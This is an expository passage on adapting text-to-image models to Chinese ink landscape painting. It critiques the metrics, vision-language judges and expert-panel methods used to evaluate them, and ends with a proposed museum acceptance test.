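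In *TangPoetryBench*, ByteDance's later Seedream 4.5 scored 91.1 out of 100 for artistic style, below OpenAI's gpt-image-1 (92.0) and Nano Banana Pro (96.0). It led on recognisability, with viewers picking the right poem out of four for 87% of its pictures, compared with 80% for Nano Banana Pro. Seedream may have learned the poems better, but about 14% of its pictures contained unwanted writing, sometimes the poem itself, which could have given viewers the answer.

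Yang and colleagues also found Google's Nano Banana about two points ahead of Seedream 4.0, Qwen-Image and GPT-Image-1.5 on Chinese painting. Their judge was trained partly on scores from Google's Gemini, which may have favoured Google's pictures. Still, none of the three tests, which have different weaknesses, ranked the Chinese generators first for style, so a developer should choose a base model by auditing it rather than by where it comes from.

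Adding Chinese-language support to an existing image generator takes less work than building a new one. *CTA-Flux* (2025) describes an adapter that lets the English-language Flux model take Chinese prompts. It tests cultural knowledge by using CLIP to compare the generated pictures with the words "Chinese" and "Caucasian". A model could do well on that test by drawing Chinese faces, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles Chinese painting.

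### Signs of a failed adaptation

The most obvious failure is memorisation. Liu and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning, a model could reproduce a training image when prompted with its caption. To check for this, a developer can generate 20 pictures from each of several training captions and compare them with the originals. If the pictures look alike, or repeat one painting's arrangement of rocks and trees, the model has memorised too much. Stopping training earlier or adding varied captions may help. Liu and colleagues also got more varied pictures by training the model to respond to a detailed caption much as it did to several plain descriptions of the same image.

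An adapted model can also apply one master's style to a whole tradition. If half the training landscapes are by Dong Yuan's followers, a request for any Chinese landscape may produce rounded hills with hemp-fibre strokes. Unadapted models often do the reverse and apply generic features of the tradition to a particular master. When Xing and colleagues gave four open generators 1,000 neutral prompts naming Qi Baishi, about 45% of the pictures had a generic ink landscape in the background. A developer can test for both problems by requesting the same subject in three schools and asking specialists to sort the results by school. If the specialists can't tell the schools apart, the model has merged them.

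The model may also lose abilities. A prompt for a photograph of a dog might produce a picture with ink outlines, or the model might stop following long prompts. To check for this, the developer should generate pictures from the same ordinary prompts and starting noise before and after training, and compare them. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by training the adapted model to behave like the original whenever a prompt left out the style's name. If the developer used a LoRA, they can also switch it off for other work.

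New stereotypes are harder to notice because they can make a picture look true to the tradition. If every landscape in the training set has a robed traveller, the model may add one even when the prompt asks for an empty valley. The developer should count such motifs in the training set and in pictures generated from prompts that don't mention them. If a motif is much more common in the generated pictures, the model has exaggerated it. If it is equally common in both, the training set itself may overrepresent it, and practitioners who know the tradition should decide whether to add other works.

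## Judging whether an adapted model is faithful to the tradition

A model can pass the checks for memorised paintings and merged schools and still make poor ink landscapes. Developers usually judge quality with computed scores, because software can score a thousand pictures in minutes, which helps when choosing between fifty training runs. But the common scores were not designed to measure line, ink and space in a particular tradition, so a developer who relies on them could approve a model whose rivers still narrow to a vanishing point.

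### What the usual scores measure

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. *AEGIS* (2026), which uses it to check artificial scientific images, describes it as a distance between two groups of embeddings from an older vision model called Inception. Each group has an average *μ* and a covariance *Σ*, which records how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. With *r* for real and *g* for generated,

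FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better.

FID cannot score a single picture. Inception was trained to classify photographs at about 300 pixels a side, so it is unlikely to have learned the difference between hemp-fibre and axe-cut strokes. Its embeddings usually have 2,048 numbers, so their covariance has about 2.1 million separate entries, and thirty held-out landscapes are far too few to estimate them. A model that copied its training paintings would also get an excellent FID against those paintings.

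CLIP similarity between a picture and its prompt can catch a missing waterfall but probably not the wrong kind of distance. In Chang and Chen's test of everyday cultural scenes, it barely beat chance. *UI-Bench* (2025), a test of software that designs websites, cites several studies in which FID and CLIP scores contradicted people's preferences, and uses blind comparisons by experts instead. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) describes a way to check CLIP scores against ratings from people who judge only pictures of their own country.

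A developer can run a smaller check before using CLIP. For each of thirty genuine landscapes, the developer writes one caption with the right distance and one with the wrong distance, then counts how often CLIP prefers the right one. If it does so about fifteen times, which is what guessing would produce, a higher CLIP score is no evidence that a model handles space better.

### The CSD style score

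CSD (the Contrastive Style Descriptor), the style model that Jia and colleagues tested on *WeART*, looks more promising. Its makers trained it on about half a million images with tags for artists, media and movements. It gives each picture an embedding of 768 numbers. To score a generated picture, developers average the cosine similarities between its embedding and those of several works by the artist it is supposed to imitate.

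A high score is evidence of an artist's style only if the artist's own works resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested this on 1,645 works by 89 artists. For each artist *k* he calculated

g = w − c

where *w* is the median cosine between pairs of works by *k*, and *c* is the median cosine between works by *k* and works by the closest other artist. If *g* is negative, another artist's works are closer to those of *k* than they are to each other.

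For 20 of the 89 artists, two works by the same artist were typically less similar than a work by that artist and one by another artist. For example, two paintings by the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan had a median cosine similarity of 0.289, compared with 0.319 for a Levitan and a painting by Ivan Shishkin. Many of the individual cases are doubtful, since the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for only three of the 20 artists. The overall rate is more reliable, since it was between 19% and 28% in three different collections with ten works per artist.

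Frochte then asked four current generators (Seedream 5.5, FLUX 3, Kling 3 Omni and Nano Banana 2) for pictures in the style of each of eight artists and checked whether each picture scored highest for the artist in the prompt.

| Artist | Gap | Genuine works with the right artist first | Generated pictures with the right artist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goya | 0.255 | 6 of 6 | 23 of 23 |
| Sharaku | 0.193 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
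| Hals | 0.200 | 5 of 6 | 21 of 24 |
| Grimshaw | 0.268 | 6 of 6 | 20 of 24 |
| Levitan | −0.030 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Zurbarán | −0.008 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 23 |
| Kyōsai | −0.085 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 21 |
| Doré | −0.066 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

The last four rows don't show that the generators failed, because the artists' genuine works failed too. A perfect imitation of Kyōsai would probably get the same result.

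Goya's perfect score is misleading in the other direction. All his works in the collection were etchings, and hardly any other artist there was represented mainly by prints. When Frochte removed Goya's name from the prompts and left only the technique and the subject, all 18 new pictures still scored highest for Goya because they looked like etchings. An ink landscape could likewise score well just by looking like ink on paper.

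#### Non-Western artists

For the collection, Frochte added fourteen artists from Japan, China, Korea, Persia, India and Mexico to a mostly Western list. Three of the seven Japanese additions (Kyōsai, Tōhaku and Hiroshige) had negative gaps, compared with 17 of the other 82 artists. Seven artists are too few to show that CSD is worse for Japanese art. In all three cases the closest competitor was also Japanese, so the error was in the artist rather than the tradition, much as it was with Levitan.

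A positive gap is easier to get when an artist has few rivals from the same tradition. The collection had only one painter of Persian miniatures, who therefore had no close Persian rival. The Ming-dynasty painter Shen Zhou had a positive gap, but he had hardly any Chinese rivals. In another collection, Frochte drew 128 artists from a single style class and found negative gaps for 25.9% of them, compared with 13.6% when the artists came from ten classes. A test of Chinese landscape schools would resemble the single-class case, because all the painters would use related techniques on related subjects.

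Adapting the generator didn't solve the problem. Frochte trained a LoRA on Kyōsai's work, and only 2 of 60 pictures were closer to Kyōsai than to Sharaku. A corrected score raised that to 44. It reduces the score of pictures that lie in crowded parts of the embedding space:

corrected score = 2s − r(picture) − r(artist)

Here *s* is the ordinary score, *r*(picture) is the picture's average cosine to its 15 nearest neighbours, and *r*(artist) is the average of *r*(picture) over the artist's works. The same correction raised Levitan's count only from 9 to 18 of 60, and left the Victorian painter Frederic Leighton at 2 of 57. All the non-Western artists in the tests on generated pictures were Japanese, so the correction may not work for Chinese schools.

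A museum with 300 ink landscapes could calculate the gap for each school in an afternoon. It should compare ink paintings only with each other and vary the subjects, since Frochte found that matching the technique helped and matching the subject made things worse. Where a school's gap is negative or close to zero, the museum shouldn't use CSD to judge imitations of it. Even a good result reveals little about composition in scrolls, because the standard version of CSD analyzes only a square from the middle of the picture. That square covers a twentieth of a handscroll that is twenty times as long as it is high.

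### Can a vision-language model be the judge?

A vision-language model can at least explain its assessment in words. For a generated landscape, it could identify the brushstrokes and describe what is wrong with the space. The quality of the explanation depends on how well such models have learned the tradition.

*Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well fifteen models critique art from six traditions. Each model received images of 294 works, with the title, artist and culture of each, and wrote critiques in Chinese and English. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each critique with an expert's from VULCA-Bench, the team's own collection, and scored it from 1 to 5 for coverage, cultural fit, depth, accuracy and quality of writing.

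Critiques of Chinese works scored 0.39 points lower on average than critiques of Western works, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*d* = 0.74). Thirteen of the 15 models did worse on the Chinese works.

The scores are for the critiques, not the paintings, and they aren't evidence about image generators, since none of the models made images. They matter here because a developer may want to use one of these models to judge generated landscapes. One critique of Wang Jian's landscape album named hemp-fibre strokes and traced them to earlier painters, and it scored 4.80. A critique of Shen Zhou's *Farewell at Jingjiang* called the composition reasonable and the brushwork exquisite, and it scored 2.45. Those remarks could describe almost any ink painting, including a bad one, so the second critic would be useless as a judge.

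#### Does the gap survive the checks?

More than half of the Chinese works were landscapes, while the Western ones were more varied, so the gap might have reflected the difficulty of writing about landscapes. When Yu and colleagues compared only landscapes, the gap hardly changed, at 0.40 points (*d* = 0.93), which makes genre an unlikely explanation. They describe this as a stronger effect, but *d* rose because scores for landscape critiques varied less, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 instead of 0.53.

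For the second check, which was meant to test the judge for bias, the researchers removed the label "Chinese" or "Western" from the judge's instructions for 50 critiques by GPT-4o. The gap grew from 0.54 to 0.61. They conclude that this rules out bias in the judge, which is too strong. A critique that discusses hemp-fibre strokes and the Ming dynasty is obviously about a Chinese painting, so removing the label doesn't hide the tradition from the judge.

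The choice of judge is a bigger worry. The researchers measured how closely pairs of judges agreed in their scores, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The best pair they report reached 0.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 reached −0.50, which means that the critiques one scored higher tended to be the ones the other scored lower. The researchers attribute the poor agreement to judges using the scoring scale differently, and GPT-4o did give an average of 4.52 while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.42. But a difference in generosity can only pull this measure towards zero, so it can't explain a negative value.

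They then chose one judge, partly because it showed a "consistent cultural gap direction". Choosing a judge for that reason and then reporting the gap it finds is somewhat circular.

Human experts agreed with each other only moderately. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.54 on coverage and writing, and 0.35 on cultural fit, depth and accuracy, the three dimensions that require interpretation. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences of opinion about art, but it also limits how precisely anyone can check the judge.

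The researchers used 295 human-scored critiques to adjust the judge's scores *S*:

S* = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aS + b)))

On 155 other critiques, this adjustment reduced the average error by only 1.7%, from 0.454 to 0.446. It made the scores less accurate for Islamic and Indian art. The formula couldn't have removed a cultural bias, because *a* and *b* are the same for every tradition. If the judge scores critiques of Chinese art half a point too low, its scores for them will still be too low after the adjustment. A much better test would compare the human scores for the 99 Chinese and 97 Western critiques in the human-scored set. If people also scored the Chinese ones about 0.4 points lower, the judge would not be the cause of the gap.

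The effective sample is also smaller than the 750 or so critiques on each side, because those critiques covered only 50 works per side, and fifteen critiques of the same painting aren't independent. If the 50 Western works were more famous than the Chinese ones, the models would have had more to repeat about them. So the gap probably exists for these models and this judge, but its size and cause are uncertain.

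#### Other tests and newer models

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and results for current ones could differ. The gap may be smaller in newer models, though the evidence for this is a comparison of only two. GPT-4o-mini, one of the oldest in the study, had the largest gap at 1.08 points, while GPT-5.2, one of the newest, did 0.07 points better on the Chinese works.

Tests with fixed answers don't depend on a judge's opinion. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) includes a small pilot in which GPT-4o identified the style and period of 67.9% of Western artefacts and 60.3% of Indian ones. When asked which materials were available when an object was made, it scored 97.6% on Western artefacts and 85.3% on Indian ones. The lower scores on Indian artefacts are consistent with the critiques, but the pilot used only 84 Western objects, all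 from one American museum, and GPT-4o is an old model.

*CArtBench* (2026) tested newer models on Chinese art from the Palace Museum in Beijing. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, the best of them, answered 84% of 14,421 questions correctly, but only 56% of those that required inferring a period from style. In another task, the models saw ten pairs of paintings, each with a genuine work and a close imitation. The best models picked the genuine work in six pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well 38% of the time.

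Ten pairs are too few to rank the models, but the expert reviewers did identify a pattern in the errors. They said the models put too much weight on inscriptions, seals and rich detail, and too little on whether the brushwork and ink were coherent across the whole picture. A model with this weakness might overrate a generated landscape because it has a convincing red seal. Before using any model as a judge, a developer should repeat the pairs test on it with genuine landscapes and generated ones that specialists have rejected.

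### HanMoVLM and auction prices

Training a judge for one tradition may work better than using a general model. Yang and colleagues built HanMoVLM from small versions of Qwen3-VL, training it on 13,162 Chinese paintings and testing it on 600. The model describes the picture, identifies its genre, picks out details to examine, applies the genre's criteria and gives a score from 0 to 5.

The instructions for landscapes cover whether the texture strokes suit the rocks, whether the shifting viewpoint feels natural and whether blank paper helps to create space. They also include a warning against rewarding a picture merely for being neat or decorative. These are good criteria for judging the opening example of an ink landscape in European perspective, but there is a problem with the scores that the model learned to predict.

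The genuine paintings came from auction records. Those in the top tenth by valuation got 5, the next half got 4, and the rest got 3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the generated pictures 0 to 3, and human experts reviewed the scores. Yang and colleagues rightly argue that a valuation is a human assessment of a painting's worth, and auctioneers have reason to make it carefully. But they are estimating what someone will pay, which depends on who painted the work, who owned it, its size, its condition and what is in fashion. A hasty sketch by a famous painter can easily be worth more than an excellent landscape by an unknown one.

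Langfeld and Bauduin noted that market prices are also one place where a canon is visible. A judge model trained on prices will tend to give higher scores to the kind of work collectors already prefer, and a developer who uses those scores to choose pictures will push the generator toward that work too. Living painters with no auction record don't appear in such data.

The scale also lets a program do well just by telling genuine paintings from generated ones, because every genuine painting gets at least 3 and every generated one gets at most 3. Suppose the test set had equal numbers of pictures at each score, with half of the 3s genuine. A program that answered 4 for every genuine painting and 1 for every generated one would be exactly right a third of the time, with an average error of 0.75. The larger HanMoVLM was right 46.7% of the time, with an average error of 0.63. That is better,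 but perhaps by less than the comparison with its untrained base model (18.5% and 1.56) suggests.

The best evidence for HanMoVLM comes from a separate study in which 43 researchers with backgrounds in Chinese painting ranked generated pictures. The table uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column converts tau into the share of picture pairs that are in the same order as in the human ranking, assuming no ties.

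| Scorer | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| HanMoVLM, larger version | 0.76 | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.12 | 56% |
| PickScore | 0.11 | 55% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.15 | 42% |
| An aesthetic predictor | −0.26 | 37% |

The aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing. The reported figures are consistent with a study of only 22 sets of four pictures, so the exact values could easily change. The large difference between HanMoVLM and the general scorers is less likely to be due to chance.

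Auction prices matter less for this result because all the pictures were generated, so HanMoVLM could be a reasonable tool for picking the best of eight candidates. Developers should not also use it to evaluate the finished system, since the system will already have selected pictures with whatever qualities HanMoVLM overrates. A developer who wants to keep auction prices as labels should first show painters pairs of genuine landscapes with very different valuations, without naming the artists, and see whether they prefer the expensive ones.

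### Dialogue with artists and curators

Scores and rubrics can only reveal problems that someone thought to look for. In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) tried a much more open method, bringing together three artists and three commentators (an art historian, an architectural historian and a museum curator) with expertise in the Persian Gulf. The idea comes from the sociologist Howard Becker, who studied art as the work of a network of artists, critics, curators and audiences.

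The group held a workshop to discuss the artists' plans. The artists then spent several weeks working with generators of their choice, keeping logs and talking to the commentators. At a second workshop, the group discussed the results much as critics and curators might discuss an exhibition.

One artist used a generator to add protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" to images of historical carpets and ceramics. The artist liked how the lettering seemed to be part of the weave, but the text was gibberish. An ordinary auditor would record this as a false inscription, a common fault in generators of the time. It reminded the curator of nineteenth-century orientalist paintings of carpets, whose artists "go squiggle, squiggle, squiggle". The group also connected it with the imitation Arabic script in Byzantine and Renaissance art. The fault was worse than an ordinary spelling mistake because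 it repeated an old habit of treating a language as decoration.

The artist also thought of using the fault deliberately to criticise that same history. So false script could ruin a picture or be the point of it, depending on the picture's purpose. A rubric that checks whether text is legible would miss this.

Participants also questioned whether the tool should be given more knowledge of the culture at all. One artist trained three models, one each on Instagram photographs, old photographs from an archive of Qajar-era women and traditional Iranian paintings, and imagined a shared library that anyone could correct. The art historian was uneasy about giving technology a complete knowledge of Iran and suggested that the country might keep some secrets. The historian and another artist proposed the opposite, a library that only certain people could use. Similarity scores cannot reveal such concerns,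 and a developer would want to hear them before collecting the data.

The method is hard to repeat because a different curator might not have mentioned orientalist painting. The researchers found the participants through their professional networks, and all three artists already worked with digital tools, so the study left out people who reject generators altogether. Some participants also co-authored the paper, and researchers from an AI laboratory led the discussions. Because the method produces conversations, developers can't use it to determine whether one version of a model is better than another.

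Qadri and colleagues were looking for new questions, so it would be unfair to judge their method as a measurement tool. A museum can use it before writing a rubric, by having painters, curators and teachers work with the unfinished model for a few weeks. Their complaints would become items for a specialist panel to check. The false script, for instance, would count as a serious error rather than a minor one.

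### An acceptance test for the Chinese landscape model

Suppose the museum from the previous section, which held out 30 of its 300 ink landscapes, wants to offer its adapted model to art students. The following test would take each specialist about six hours. The museum should write down the whole plan, including what counts as failure, before anyone generates a test picture.

The museum writes 60 short prompts that nobody used while developing the model. Thirty describe the subjects of the held-out paintings, and thirty describe new subjects, including some modern ones such as a motorway in the mountains. The adapted model and the original model each make one picture per prompt. If students will receive the best of eight pictures, the test should also use the best of eight, but nobody may pick the pictures by hand.

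Five specialists judge the 120 generated pictures and the 30 genuine works. They should include practising painters from at least two schools, and none of them should have chosen the training images or written the captions. They see the pictures at the same size, in random order and without labels. Yellowed paper would reveal which paintings are old, so some of the genuine works should be recent, and the museum should adjust the paper colour of the rest. If a specialist recognises a painting, they say so, and the museum drops that answer.

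The panel would judge pictures in two stages, as the experts in *CArtBench* did when rating written interpretations. Those experts first rejected texts with major misreadings or invented facts, then rated the rest from 1 to 5. The panel would first look for errors that make a picture unacceptable.

| Criterion | Unacceptable | Rated from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A single vanishing point that the school doesn't explain | How well high, deep or level distance organises the picture |
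| Brush and ink | Strokes that dissolve into photographic texture | Variety and control of strokes and tones |
| Blank paper | Gaps that look like damage or unfinished areas | How well bare paper works as mist, water or sky |
| Inscriptions and seals | Meaningless text or a real painter's signature | Not rated |
| Whole picture | Features that clearly belong to another tradition | Spirit resonance, with the parts of the picture that support the verdict |

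The exception for schools covers court painters such as Castiglione. A picture fails if at least three of the five specialists find an unacceptable error in it. The specialists then see the adapted and original models' pictures for each prompt side by side, still unlabelled, and choose the better ink landscape.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| More than 3 of the 30 genuine works fail | The test is invalid, and the museum revises the rubric |
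| More than 6 of the adapted model's 60 pictures fail | The model fails |
| The panel prefers the adapted model for fewer than 40 of the 60 prompts | The model fails, because the adaptation achieved too little |
| The panel splits three to two on more than 15 of the adapted model's 60 pictures | No decision until the museum understands the disagreement |
| None of these | The model passes for use by students |

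The limit of six allows for luck. A model that makes an unacceptable picture one time in five on average has about a 3% chance of staying within the limit, while one that does so one time in twenty has about a 97% chance. A model no better than the original would win at least 40 of 60 comparisons less than 1% of the time. These limits are examples. A museum printing the pictures in a textbook should allow fewer failures, while a painter looking for ideas might accept many more.

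The museum should publish each specialist's results beside the panel's and report how closely the specialists agreed on each criterion. If the painters from one school reject most of the pictures and the others accept them, the museum could name the model after the schools whose painters accept it, or go back to the captions for the school that rejected them. It can also record FID and CSD scores to see whether they follow the panel's verdicts closely enough to help choose between later versions, but the scores shouldn't affect the decision.

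If a model fails, the museum should test it again after changing it. The developers will have read the specialists' comments on these 60 prompts, so the next version may improve only on those subjects. The museum should write new prompts for each test and save some of the 30 held-out paintings for the second.
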